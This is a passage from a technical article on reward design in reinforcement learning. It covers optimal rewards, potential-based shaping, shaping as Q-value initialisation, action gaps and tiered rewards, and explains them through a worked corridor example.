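| Taxi (collect and deliver a passenger) | Sampled search with learned values | about 4 ms |

The exact times in milliseconds depend on 2012 computers, but the pattern fits the hump that Sorg describes. In the smallest grid, a planner of depth 11 acts optimally, so time spent on the reward is wasted. In the two larger grids, when the planner had to learn its model, the agent that searched for a reward did better at every setting, partly because rewards for exploring also improved the model.

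Some critics also failed on the taxi task. Each critic had 36 rewards to choose from, most of them for having the taxi or the passenger in a particular place. A critic that looked for a single reward to use throughout did poorly, because none of the rewards is much use for a whole trip. A critic that learned which reward to use in which state did well, in effect by setting subgoals, but it failed when the actor also had to learn its model. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the actor's changing behaviour may have misled the critic.

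The next experiments used the board game Othello, whose standard 8 × 8 board has roughly 10²⁸ positions. The designed reward was a weighted sum over the pieces on the 64 squares, and the critic adjusted the weights over 30,000 games against a fixed opponent. With the same search settings, the reward-learning agent sometimes took nearly twice as long per move as the ordinary planner, but it still won more games when both had equal time per move.

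However, the two agents differed in more than how they spent their time. In the smallest grid, the rewards could include the distance to the food, which the ordinary planner never received as a hint. In Othello, the critic learned from one game to the next, and the ordinary planner did not. A fairer comparison might use a planner that learns to evaluate board positions and applies that evaluation where the lookahead ends. Sorg made that comparison in Othello and other tasks, and reports that learned rewards did better.

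### Tests since 2020

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, use the same framework to ask why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. Their agent is a Q-learner with a short life, and its reward is

$$f = w_1 r + w_2\,\big(r - Q(s,a)\big) + w_3\,(r - \rho).$$

The second term represents habituation, since a reward counts for less when the agent already expected it. The third compares the reward with an aspiration level $\rho$ that the designer sets. Dubey and colleagues searched a grid of weights and aspiration levels and found that agents with these terms learned faster and collected more objective reward in a wide range of environments, especially where rewards were sparse or changed over time. If the designed reward represents happiness, as the researchers assume, these agents were also less happy. The agents did badly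 when the aspiration level was too high or when many options were nearly alike.

The comparison term helps because it lowers every reward by a constant, which makes a Q-learner explore more, as Singh and colleagues had already found. Habituation also turns out to be less exotic than it looks. Putting $f$ into the Q-learning rule and collecting terms gives

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(1+w_2)\left[\frac{(w_1+w_2+w_3)\,r - w_3\rho}{1+w_2} + \frac{\gamma}{1+w_2}\max_b Q(s',b) - Q\right].$$

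This is ordinary Q-learning with a larger step size, a smaller discount factor, and an objective reward that has been rescaled and lowered. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, for example, the agent learns as if $\gamma$ were 0.6. A designer could build the same learner by tuning those settings directly. The comparison agents trained on the objective reward alone, without the free constant that Singh and colleagues allow their baseline, so some of the reported gain may come from tuning.

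Larger learners need a different way to search for rewards. According to the review *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), evolving rewards as small programs was flexible but took many evaluations, while methods that needed fewer required a fixed family of rewards or access to the learner's optimisation process.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested the framework on agents that learn with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, in small grid puzzles with keys and doors. The agents' limit is a budget of 2 million steps on tasks with sparse rewards. Each candidate reward has twelve parameters, which set how much the agent earns for seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping it, or opening or closing a door, and how quickly each of these becomes rewarding again. Metoyer compared an evolutionary search with random sampling, at 120 candidates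 each. Including re-evaluation of the best candidates, this took 1,560 training runs, or about 3 billion steps.

Some of the evolutionary search's results were luck. With fresh random seeds, its three best candidates scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, while the three best randomly sampled candidates scored slightly higher. On the tasks used for the search, the evolved reward did not beat the randomly sampled one in either of the planned tests.

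On a puzzle that the search had never used, the evolved reward beat the objective reward, a standard novelty bonus and the randomly sampled reward. But agents trained with the evolved reward solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs. Agents trained with a reward that Metoyer designed by hand, with terms specific to that puzzle's key and locked door, solved it in all 20.

Metoyer then retrained the agent on one of the original tasks with an extra action that reset all its needs without penalty, which gave it the bonus directly. The success rate, averaged over training, fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than with the objective reward alone. This action was not available during the search, so the search could not have favoured rewards that still work when it is.

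## Changing the reward without changing the best behaviour

Metoyer's agent solved its puzzle less often once it could get its bonus without solving anything. Designers who added rewards by hand met the same problem in the 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught a program to ride a simulated bicycle, first to stay upright and then to reach a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

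Researchers call adding such rewards "shaping", a word psychologists use for training an animal by rewarding behaviour that gets closer and closer to what they want. In a similar example from Brown University course slides (2024), a robot footballer is rewarded for getting the ball and can collect more reward by touching it than by scoring.

In the bicycle task, as in the foraging grids, a less limited learner gains less from a designed reward. Randløv and Alstrøm used shaping rewards, with one neural network to balance and another to steer. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), later and more capable algorithms train a single agent to do both without shaping rewards.

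In the corridor, suppose a teacher adds 0.3 for each move right from state 2. An agent in state 3 can step back to state 2 and move right again, which earns the 0.3 one step late, worth 0.27, and puts it back in state 3. Doing this for ever is worth

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.9^2} = 1.42,$$

while walking out from state 3 is worth 0.81. Even in state 5, next to the exit, turning back for the bonus is worth 0.81 × 1.42 = 1.15, against 1 for leaving. The best policy never leaves, wherever the agent starts. A Q-learner might still walk out early in training, before it has learned what the loop is worth, but more training makes it worse by the objective reward.

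A bonus below 0.171 would have been safe, because the loop would then be worth less than the exit. That limit depends on the discount factor, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it falls to about 0.02, because a learner that discounts less gives more weight to later laps. A teacher who picks a bonus by intuition would have to keep it below the limit for every loop in the task.

### A score for every state

The bicycle program could approach the goal for a reward and retreat for free, so one remedy is to charge for the retreat. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what the charge has to be. The teacher gives every state a score $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and adds the discounted change in score to the reward for each move:

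$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They proved that $R + F$ and $R$ have exactly the same optimal policies for any potential, even a badly chosen one.

The proof adds up the extra rewards an agent collects as it passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

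Each score between the first and last appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, so the two cancel. After $T$ steps, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remain. The agent can't change the first term, because it is already in $s_0$ when it starts to choose. The second shrinks to zero as $T$ grows if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the scores are bounded. If the task has episodes, the end of an episode counts as a state with score 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the theorem also requires every policy to reach the end eventually.

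For every policy $\pi$ it follows that

$$V^\pi_{R+F}(s) = V^\pi_R(s) - \Phi(s).$$

The value of a state drops by the same amount whichever policy the agent follows, so the theorem covers more than the best policy, as Klassen (2016) points out in slides. If a learner's policy falls 0.05 short of the best under the designed reward, it also falls 0.05 short under the objective reward.

In the corridor example, the teacher could turn the faulty bonus into a potential by giving states 3, 4 and 5 a score of 0.3 and states 1 and 2 a score of 0. Moving right from state 2 then gives a reward of 0.27, and moving left from state 3 gives −0.3. Each move among states 3 to 5 gives −0.03, and the exit gives 0.7 instead of 1. A lap from state 3 to state 2 and back is worth −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.27 = −0.057, and repeating it for ever is worth −0.3. Walking out from state 3 is worth 0.51, which is 0.81 more than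 repeating the lap for ever, the same difference as under the objective reward.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse: any change that is not potential-based, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, can make a bad policy optimal in some task. Such a change can still be harmless in a particular task. For example, the penalty of 1 for every "left" is not potential-based, and it leaves the best policy in the corridor unchanged, but it would trap the agent if the exit were at the other end. A potential that increases toward the wrong end would slow learning, but the best policy would still be to leave. A teacher who knows the transitions can therefore use more kinds of reward than one who does not, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* describes the full set for a known task. A teacher may also ask only for invariance, a weaker condition than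 the theorem guarantees, which lets some optimal policies stop being optimal.

### Choosing the scores

The theorem does not show which potential will help. Klassen notes that if $\Phi = V^*$, the best achievable value of every state becomes 0 and learning becomes easy. In the corridor, the total reward for "right" in state 1 is then 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.6561 = 0. It is also 0 in every other state, including state 5, where the score of 1 cancels the reward of 1 for leaving.

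| State | Designed reward for "right" | Designed reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.066 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.139 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.19 |

Each reward for "left" equals the total loss from going left once and then acting optimally. The learner receives this loss immediately, whereas under the objective reward it receives it only at the exit, up to six steps later. A depth-1 planner with a correct model takes 21 steps on average to exit under the objective reward, but goes straight to the exit in 5 steps under the new one.

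A teacher who can compute $V^*$ has already solved the task, so it is more useful to know how well a rough guess works. A very rough guess is enough for the depth-1 planner. In states 1 to 4, the planner only compares the scores of the states it could land in, so it goes right whenever the scores rise towards the exit. In state 5, it leaves as long as state 4 scores less than 1.11.

Ng and colleagues build their potentials from distances and subgoals. In one test task, an agent has to reach the opposite corner of a grid and gets a reward of −1 for each step. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so the agent makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, and they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A state 10 squares from the goal has a potential of −12.5. They also tried half of that potential. In another task, the agent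 has to collect four flags in order and then go to the goal, which makes five subgoals. If $n$ subgoals are done and $t$ is an estimate of the steps the whole task takes, the potential is $-t\,(5 - n - 0.5)/5$, so it is $-t/2$ for an agent with two flags. The teacher can set both potentials with a rough idea of the distances, without knowing the best policy.

### A potential as a first guess

For a Q-learner, a potential does the same job as a set of starting estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners. The first starts with some table of estimates $Q$ and receives the shaping rewards. The second adds $\Phi(s)$ to the starting estimate of every action in state $s$ and trains on the objective reward alone. After the same experience, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

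$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a),$$

and the second in proportion to

$$r + \gamma\max_b\big[Q(s',b) + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big].$$

The two expressions are equal, so the tables always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Both learners therefore behave identically under any rule that chooses actions by the differences between the actions' estimated values, such as taking the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. The result also holds for Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning and the method Randløv and Alstrøm used.

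In the corridor, a Q-learner whose estimates start at 0 moves at random throughout its first episode and takes 30 steps on average to get out. Training on the rewards in the table above is equivalent to starting with $V^*$ as the estimate for both actions in each state. In either case, the first time the learner goes left in a state, its estimate for "left" drops below its estimate for "right", and it goes left there again only when it takes one of its occasional random actions. Without those random actions, it makes at most one mistake per state and gets out in at most 14 steps, or about 11 on average.

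The equivalence also shows how a potential can do damage without changing the best policy. Suppose the teacher gives every state in the corridor a score of −1. Each move inside then pays 0.1 and the exit pays 2. Leaving is still optimal, since staying inside for ever is worth 1 and walking out from state 1 is worth 1.66. But a Q-learner that starts at 0 gets a small reward for whatever it tries first in a state, so that action looks better than the one it has not tried, and it repeats it. Unless its first choice is "right" in all five states, which has a probability of 1 in 32, it goes round in a loop until a random action frees it. (Wiewiora remarks that no loop can bring a net gain from potential-based shaping. With discounting, this requires scores that are not negative.)

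Wiewiora draws the same lesson from earlier work on starting estimates. A learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal if its estimates start too low, but only polynomial time if they start high and the environment has no randomness. He suggests that when the estimates are stored in a table, the designer might as well set their starting values directly and leave the reward alone. He thinks shaping could still help with continuous states, where there is no table to fill in.

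A policy-gradient learner has no starting estimates, so a potential affects it by changing the return that follows each action. An agent that goes left from state 3 and then walks straight out gets a return of 0.656 from that point, so it becomes more likely to go left again. Using $V^*$ as the potential measures the return relative to the optimal value of state 3, which gives 0.656 − 0.81 = −0.154, so the agent becomes less likely to go left again.

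### Potentials and optimal rewards for planners

A planner that simulates $H$ steps adds up the first $H$ shaping rewards. All but two terms cancel, leaving $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second term is the same for all its plans, since every plan starts in $s_0$, so the potential acts as a bonus for the state where a plan stops. Chess programs have used such a bonus since Claude Shannon proposed it in 1950. They look a few moves ahead and then score the position they have reached. Sorg, Singh and Lewis call this leaf evaluation in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, and prove that every leaf evaluation has an equivalent potential-based reward and vice versa.

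If a planner's only limit is its search depth and its model is correct, scoring the last state with $V^*$ makes up for everything beyond the lookahead, so solving the optimal reward problem cannot produce a better reward. In the corridor, a potential could have given the shallow planners every gain they got from the 0.5 bonus, without trapping the deeper planners.

A general reward can still favour one of two routes that start in the same state, end in the same state and take the same number of steps, whereas a potential must give both the same total. Sorg and colleagues argue that this matters for planners that also make errors before the end of their lookahead, such as Sparse Sampling and UCT. Sparse Sampling tries each action in simulation only a few times, so its estimates are noisy, and because it always picks the highest of several noisy estimates, they also come out too high. UCT,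 a method widely used for games, simulates whole sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones, but its early simulations include bad moves that lower the estimates. A potential in effect only adds a score for the last state, so it does little to correct these earlier errors.

They tested this in 5 × 5 mazes, which Sorg describes in more detail in his thesis. Each maze has 8 pits that send the agent back to the start, and a move goes sideways one time in five. The agents planned with Sparse Sampling, which tried each action twice at every point in its lookahead. Some agents learned a potential, with one number per state, and others learned a general reward, with one number for each combination of state, action and next state. At every depth tested, from 1 to 4, agents with the general reward collected more objective reward than those with a potential and came close to the best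 possible behaviour. The general reward also did better with UCT at depths 5 and 15, in mazes without the random sideways moves. With Sparse Sampling, even when the exact $V^*$ scored the last state, a planner of depth 3 did worse than one of depth 1, because the deeper lookahead adds more sampling errors.

The comparison somewhat favours the general reward. A table with an entry for every move can make any chosen move look best, so it can store a whole policy, leaving the planner little to do. The general reward also lacks invariance, so it is not guaranteed to suit a better planner.

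### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation depends on details that are easy to get wrong, such as using the learner's own discount factor. Suppose the teacher leaves it out, adds the plain change $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, and uses twice $V^*$ as the score. In state 5, leaving gives a reward of 1 − 2 = −1. Stepping back to state 4 gives −0.2 and returning gives +0.2. Because the loss comes first, shuttling between the two states forever is worth about −0.1, so the agent never leaves. With $\gamma$ included, shuttling is worth −2, which is worse than leaving.

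Time limits cause a similar problem. Suppose the teacher wrongly gives state 1 a score of 2 and all other states 0, and stops every episode after 5 steps. If the learner counts nothing beyond the cut-off, the term $\gamma^5\Phi(s_5)$ stays in its return. The learner then prefers standing still in state 1 for 5 steps, which is worth 0.59 × 2 − 2 = −0.82, to walking out, which is worth 0.66 − 2 = −1.34. The teacher can fix this by treating the cut-off as an end state with score 0, which removes the extra term.

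A teacher may also want to change the scores during training, as estimates improve or the learner needs less help. The sum still cancels if the agent pays, on leaving a state, the same score it received on arriving:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t),$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the potential in force at step $t$. If the teacher uses $\Phi_t$ for both states, the two scores can differ and the loops come back. Imagine a potential meant to encourage variety that gives state 3 a score of 0.3 while the agent is elsewhere and 0 while the agent is in it. Computed with $\Phi_t$ throughout, each arrival from state 2 pays 0.27 and leaving is free. Going back and forth is worth 1.28 from state 3, more than the 0.81 for walking out. Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't carry over to changing scores either, because a learner sets its starting estimates only once.

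Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods whose rewards change during training, and stresses that the classical guarantee assumes a potential that does not change over time. The guarantee also needs further conditions in some parts of current learning systems. Many systems keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the learner reuses. If the stored rewards include shaping from an old potential, they no longer match the current one, so the system should store the objective reward and add the shaping when it retrieves the experience. Rescaling rewards during training can also break the cancellation, because the score on arrival and the score on departure may be multiplied by different numbers. When a neural network estimates the values, the learner may settle far from the optimum, a case the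 theorem does not cover. Bahrpeyma considers it an open question how fast a reward can change before it destabilises the learner.

### Shaping in robotics

Most tests of potential-based shaping have used grids and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares it with ordinary added rewards on a humanoid robot, where it sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage was that the results depended much less on how strongly each term was weighted. The theorem gives a reason to expect this, since a potential multiplied by ten is still a potential and so leaves the best policy unchanged. In the corridor, by contrast, the bonus for moving right from state 2 is harmless at 0.17 but changes the best policy for the worse at 0.18.

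Robot designers still mostly add rewards by hand. For navigation in tight spaces, *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) lists the usual ones as bonuses for getting closer to the goal and penalties for collisions, speed and time, which designers balance by intuition. It proposes adjusting them during training. Only some of these terms are hints. A bonus for getting closer can take the potential-based form, and then it will not lead the robot to go in circles. A collision penalty usually belongs in the objective reward instead, because a designer who minds collisions wants the penalty to change the best behaviour.

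## What makes one reward faster to learn from than another

The theorem on potentials guarantees that the best behaviour stays the same, but a learner can still take very long to find it. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) drew about 10 million random rewards for a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava pit, and kept the 5,000 whose best policy was the one they wanted. They trained a Q-learner on each for 10,000 steps. All 5,000 rewards lead to the same behaviour in the end, but the learners differed widely in how often they preferred the right action during training.

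The corridor shows where the time goes. Suppose a Q-learner has a step size of 1 and estimates that start at 0, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and breaks ties at random. Under the objective reward, it needs these average numbers of steps to get out:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 30 | 21 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The first episode is a random walk, and each episode passes the value of the exit back one more state, as with a step size of 0.5. After $k$ episodes, the learner has learned the way out from the last $k$ states, so from the second episode on, the averages equal those of planners of depth 1 to 5.

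The learner therefore spends time finding the reward and then passing its value back. The time needed to pass the value back depends on the reward horizon, the number of steps a learner must look ahead for the rewards it sees to favour the right action in every state. In the corridor, the objective reward has a horizon of 5. A potential equal to $V^*$ reduces the horizon to 1, the minimum, so there is nothing left to pass back. The time needed to find the reward depends on how the learner explores, which the designed reward can also change.

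### Paying for the goal or charging for each step

There are two equally simple ways to reward a learner for reaching a goal. One gives a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else, and the other gives −1 for every action until the learner gets there. In the corridor, both rewards have the same best policy, but they affect a Q-learner whose estimates start at 0 very differently.

Suppose the learner breaks every tie by going left. Under the goal reward, going left gives 0, so the estimates stay tied and the learner never leaves state 1. Under the step penalty, its first "left" lowers that estimate to −1, so "right" now looks better and it moves to state 2. There it tries "left" once, which lowers that estimate too. It reaches the goal after 15 steps.

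With a reward of −1 per action and a discount factor of 1, an estimate is minus the number of actions the learner thinks it needs to reach the goal. An estimate of 0 means the learner thinks it is already at the goal, which is too optimistic for every action. Under the goal reward, the true values in the corridor lie between 0.59 and 1, so an estimate of 0 is too pessimistic.

In the corridor, the charge's only effect is equivalent to raising the learner's initial value estimates. A reward of −1 per move is the same as a reward of 9 for the exit plus a potential of 10 in every state, since a move inside the corridor then gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 and the exit gives 9 − 10 = −1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a learner that receives the charge and starts with estimates of 0 behaves like one that trains on 9 for the exit and starts with estimates of 10. Dividing all rewards and values by 9 gives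 a learner that trains on the objective reward and starts with estimates of 1.11.

Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons analyzed how much the choice of reward affects learning speed. Earlier work had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge could need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a simple change to either the task's representation or the initial values avoids this exponential growth. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, extended the analysis and found that prior knowledge of how the states connect reduces the number of steps further.

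In Sowerby and colleagues' summary of the result, a Q-learner with the step penalty needs on the order of $|A||S|^2$ steps, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. In the version of the corridor where "left" sends the agent back to state 1, a random walker's time grows exponentially with the corridor's length, while the number of steps under the penalty grows no faster than the square of the length.

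Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, studied a Q-learner that has a step size of 1 and stores only its table. Its world is deterministic, and every state can be reached from every other. If no two actions in a state lead to the same place, a state has at most $n$ actions, and the worst case is of order $n^3$ steps for $n$ states. They also constructed a world in which any learner that doesn't know the effects of its actions in advance, however clever, can need $(n^3 - n)/6$ steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. Each state there has actions leading back to earlier states and only one leading onward, and an unlucky learner tries all the others first.

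So in the worst case over all such worlds, building a map of what it has seen speeds up a learner by at most a constant factor, but in particular worlds the speedup can be much larger. Koenig and Simmons describe a 101-state world where the Q-learner can need 62,475 steps or more, while a learner that explores in the same order but uses its map to take shortcuts needs at most 3,974.

These proofs cover a learner that never acts at random, while *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) covers learners that occasionally do. In one of its examples, a learner whose estimates start at 0 needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the task under a goal reward, but only polynomially under a shaped version. With the shaped reward, each episode in which the learner follows its current estimates corrects one wrong turn. The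 shaped reward also takes exponentially many episodes without the optimism of starting at 0, because the learner then has no preference between the actions along the best path and has to follow it by luck.

Learning speed therefore depends on both the reward and the starting estimates. The per-step penalty does not help the depth-1 planner, which has no starting estimates. It can also backfire when an episode can end in failure, because the learner may prefer to fail early rather than take many steps to reach the goal.

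### The action gap and the subjective discount

Sowerby and colleagues looked for properties of a reward that predict fast learning in a tabular learner. They give the teacher a target policy, $\pi^+$, and call a reward correct if its optimal policy is the target. They measure learning by counting the steps at which the learner's highest estimate is for the target action. Total reward would not be a fair comparison, since a designer can raise it by making the rewards larger.

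One of their two properties is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If the gap is small, a small error in the value estimates can make the learner prefer the wrong action. In the corridor, the gap under the objective reward is 0.19 in state 5 and only 0.066 in state 1.

The other property is a reward's subjective discount, the smallest $\tilde\gamma$ such that the target policy is optimal for every discount factor from $\tilde\gamma$ up to the real $\gamma$. The motivation is that algorithms such as Q-learning converge faster with a smaller discount factor. The teacher treats the discount factor as part of the task and so can't lower it, but some rewards would still lead to the target policy if it were lower. A discount factor of $\tilde\gamma$ corresponds to looking very roughly $1/(1-\tilde\gamma)$ steps ahead, so the subjective discount is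 similar to the reward horizon but varies continuously. Among the 5,000 random rewards, those with a low subjective discount tended to be faster to learn from, though the correlation was far from perfect.

To find good rewards without drawing them at random, Sowerby and colleagues solve a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear:

$$\max_{R,\;\delta}\ \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{aligned} Q_{\gamma}(s,\pi^+(s)) &\ge Q_{\gamma}(s,a)+\delta \\ Q_{\tilde\gamma}(s,\pi^+(s)) &\ge Q_{\tilde\gamma}(s,a)+\delta \\ -1 \le R &\le 1 \end{aligned}$$

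for every state $s$ and every action $a$ other than the target action. Here $Q_\gamma$ and $Q_{\tilde\gamma}$ are the action values of the target policy under the two discount factors. They are linear in the rewards because, once the policy is fixed, so is how often it visits each state. The limits on $R$ matter because a teacher could otherwise widen every gap by multiplying all rewards by a thousand.

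The program maximises the gap for a given $\tilde\gamma$, and the teacher tries different values of $\tilde\gamma$. Lower values can reduce the largest achievable gap, so Sowerby and colleagues require a gap of at least 0.01. On the textbook grid, random search had found rewards with subjective discounts of about 0.55. The linear program reached nearly 0, but learning was fastest at an intermediate value.

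The gain over a sensible hand-written reward was modest. The textbook's reward for this grid is −0.04 per step, +1 at the goal and −1 for the lava. The program's reward uses −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1 instead. Over 100,000 steps, the learner preferred the target action 88,364 times with the program's reward and 83,666 times with the textbook's, which is about 29% fewer wrong preferences.

### Tests on a chain of 60 states

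Sowerby and colleagues then used a longer corridor, a chain of 60 states with $\gamma = 0.95$. The learner starts at the left end and the goal is at the right end.

| Reward | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 | none (gap below 0.01) |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| Both ("combo") | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |

The gap is smallest at the left end, 59 steps from the goal, where going left wastes one step. The gap there is $0.95^{59} = 0.0485$ under the charge, a twentieth of that under the goal reward, and the sum of the two under the combination. As the measures predict, the learner did about equally well with the charge and the combination, and worse with the goal reward.

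This test can't separate the effects of the gap and optimism, since the penalty improves both. Comparing subgoal rewards separates them better. Sowerby and colleagues marked every third state as a subgoal and gave each of the 19 subgoals a reward of −0.7, against −1 for ordinary states and 1 for the goal. The learner did worse than with the combination, which had no subgoals. When the linear program chose the 19 values, they rose towards the goal, the subjective discount fell to 0.8232, and learning became much faster. A constant subgoal reward gives the learner little reason to prefer the next subgoal to the last, while rising values counteract the discounting.

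Finally, when every state could have its own reward, the program found a jagged profile with a subjective discount of 0.2128. The reward climbs for a few states, drops and climbs again. Within the range from −1 to 1, this allows larger steps between neighbouring states than a single climb would. Every reward before the goal is negative, so that no state along the way is more attractive than the goal. Learning went much worse with a second reward that was just as dense but had an action gap close to 0.

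The paper draws three recommendations from these results: penalizing each step, making subgoal rewards increase towards the goal, and using dense rewards only if they are carefully designed. The experiments all use tabular Q-learning, apart from preliminary ones with R-max, an algorithm that learns a model and assumes the best about anything it has not tried.

### Where the measures disagree

The corridor is small enough to compare the measures directly. The table gives the smallest action gap at $\gamma = 0.9$, the subjective discount with a required gap of 0.01, and the number of first-episode steps taken by the greedy Q-learner that starts at 0 and breaks ties by going left.

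| Designed reward | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount | Steps to the first exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the exit | 0.07 | 0.35 | never leaves |
| −1 for every step | 0.59 | 0.40 | 15 |
| 1 for the exit, plus potential $V^*$ | 0.07 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 for the exit, −1 for every "left" | 1.07 | 0 | 14 |

The potential doesn't change the action gap of the objective reward, however much it helps the learner, because it lowers the values of both actions in a state by the same amount. The charge scores slightly worse than the goal reward on the subjective discount, although the learner escapes with the charge and never escapes without it. Both measures depend only on the reward and the environment, but whether the learner escapes also depends on its starting estimates. If these were 1.11, the learner in the first row would also escape in 15 steps.

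The gap probably matters most when estimates are noisy. In the corridor, every move has a certain outcome and every state has its own table entry, so even a tiny gap is enough to pick the right move once the values have propagated. With random outcomes, or a neural network that blends similar states, estimation errors can easily hide a gap of 0.0024. Devidze treats learning speed as a separate property, called informativeness, that a teacher should want alongside invariance and interpretability.

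### Tiers

The linear program needs the transition probabilities and the target policy, so the teacher must have solved the task already. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, whose team includes all three of the linear program's authors, call that approach impractical. They ask the teacher only to sort the states into tiers, from worst to best, and to give all states in a tier the same reward. With $k$ tiers, the rewards must satisfy

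$$r_1 < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,r_2 < \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^2 r_3 < \dots < \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{k-1} r_k \le 0.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty for a state must be more than ten times the penalty for a state in the tier above, because a penalty of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. A single step in a lower tier is then worse than staying in the current tier forever, so the learner never gains by dropping back and climbs as fast as it can. If each corridor state is a tier and state 5 has a penalty of 1, Zhou and colleagues' recipe gives penalties of 11, 111, 1,111 and 11,111 for states 4 to 1.

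When outcomes are random, "as fast as it can" needs a definition, because one policy may reach the goal sooner while another is safer. Zhou and colleagues say that one policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and at most as likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point one of these probabilities differs. A policy that no other dominates is Pareto-optimal. They prove that a tiered reward always leads to such a policy, whatever the transition probabilities. This guarantee is weaker than invariance because the designer can't choose which Pareto-optimal policy results.

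Ordering the rewards sensibly does not guarantee an undominated policy. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards for the textbook grid in which lava was worse than ordinary squares and ordinary squares were worse than the goal, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies. In one example, the penalty is 1 for lava, 0.9 for an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, wandering forever gives a total penalty of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so falling into the lava is better than wandering.

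On Ng and colleagues' task of collecting four flags and then reaching the goal, a Q-learner learned faster with a tiered reward than with a penalty for each step. The tiered reward had one tier for each number of flags and one for the goal. Learning was slowest, by orders of magnitude, with the step penalty plus a potential that used the tier rewards as scores. In a tier with a score of −111, the potential adds 0.9 × (−111) + 111 = 11.1 to each move that stays inside the tier, which causes the same problem as a score of −1 in every state of the corridor. With very high starting estimates, the learner did much better with the potential, but still not as well as with the tiered reward.

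That potential is a weak baseline, since Ng and colleagues based their own scores for the task on estimated distances. Zhou and colleagues say that they aren't arguing against shaping, and that they avoided $V^*$ as a potential because it would contain more information than the tiers.

In other grids and a 90-state chain, learning was faster with more tiers, and always faster with the tiered reward than with the step penalty. Learning speed here means the number of steps the learner took to reach the goal for the first time. This measure favors exploration, and a learner that does well on it may still have most of its values to learn. Sowerby and colleagues' count of correct preferences reflects both exploration and value learning.

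The results mostly carried over to PPO on three small puzzles that the agent sees as images. Over 30 random seeds, the agent learned fastest with the three-tier reward in all three puzzles, though results varied widely between seeds in the four-room puzzle. Adding more tiers helped in the other two puzzles, but in the four-room puzzle five tiers worked best and each further increase made learning worse.

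Zhou and colleagues attribute this to scaling. They scale the rewards to between −1 and 0 because neural networks need rewards of moderate size. In the corridor, this leaves a penalty of 1 in state 1 but only 0.001 in state 4 and 0.00009 in state 5, and the action gap in state 5 falls to about 0.001. Scaling doesn't affect a table-based learner that starts at 0, because dividing every reward by the same number changes none of its choices. But a neural network can't tell apart states with such small penalties, which are the ones closest to the goal.

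### When a hint lets the learner skip states

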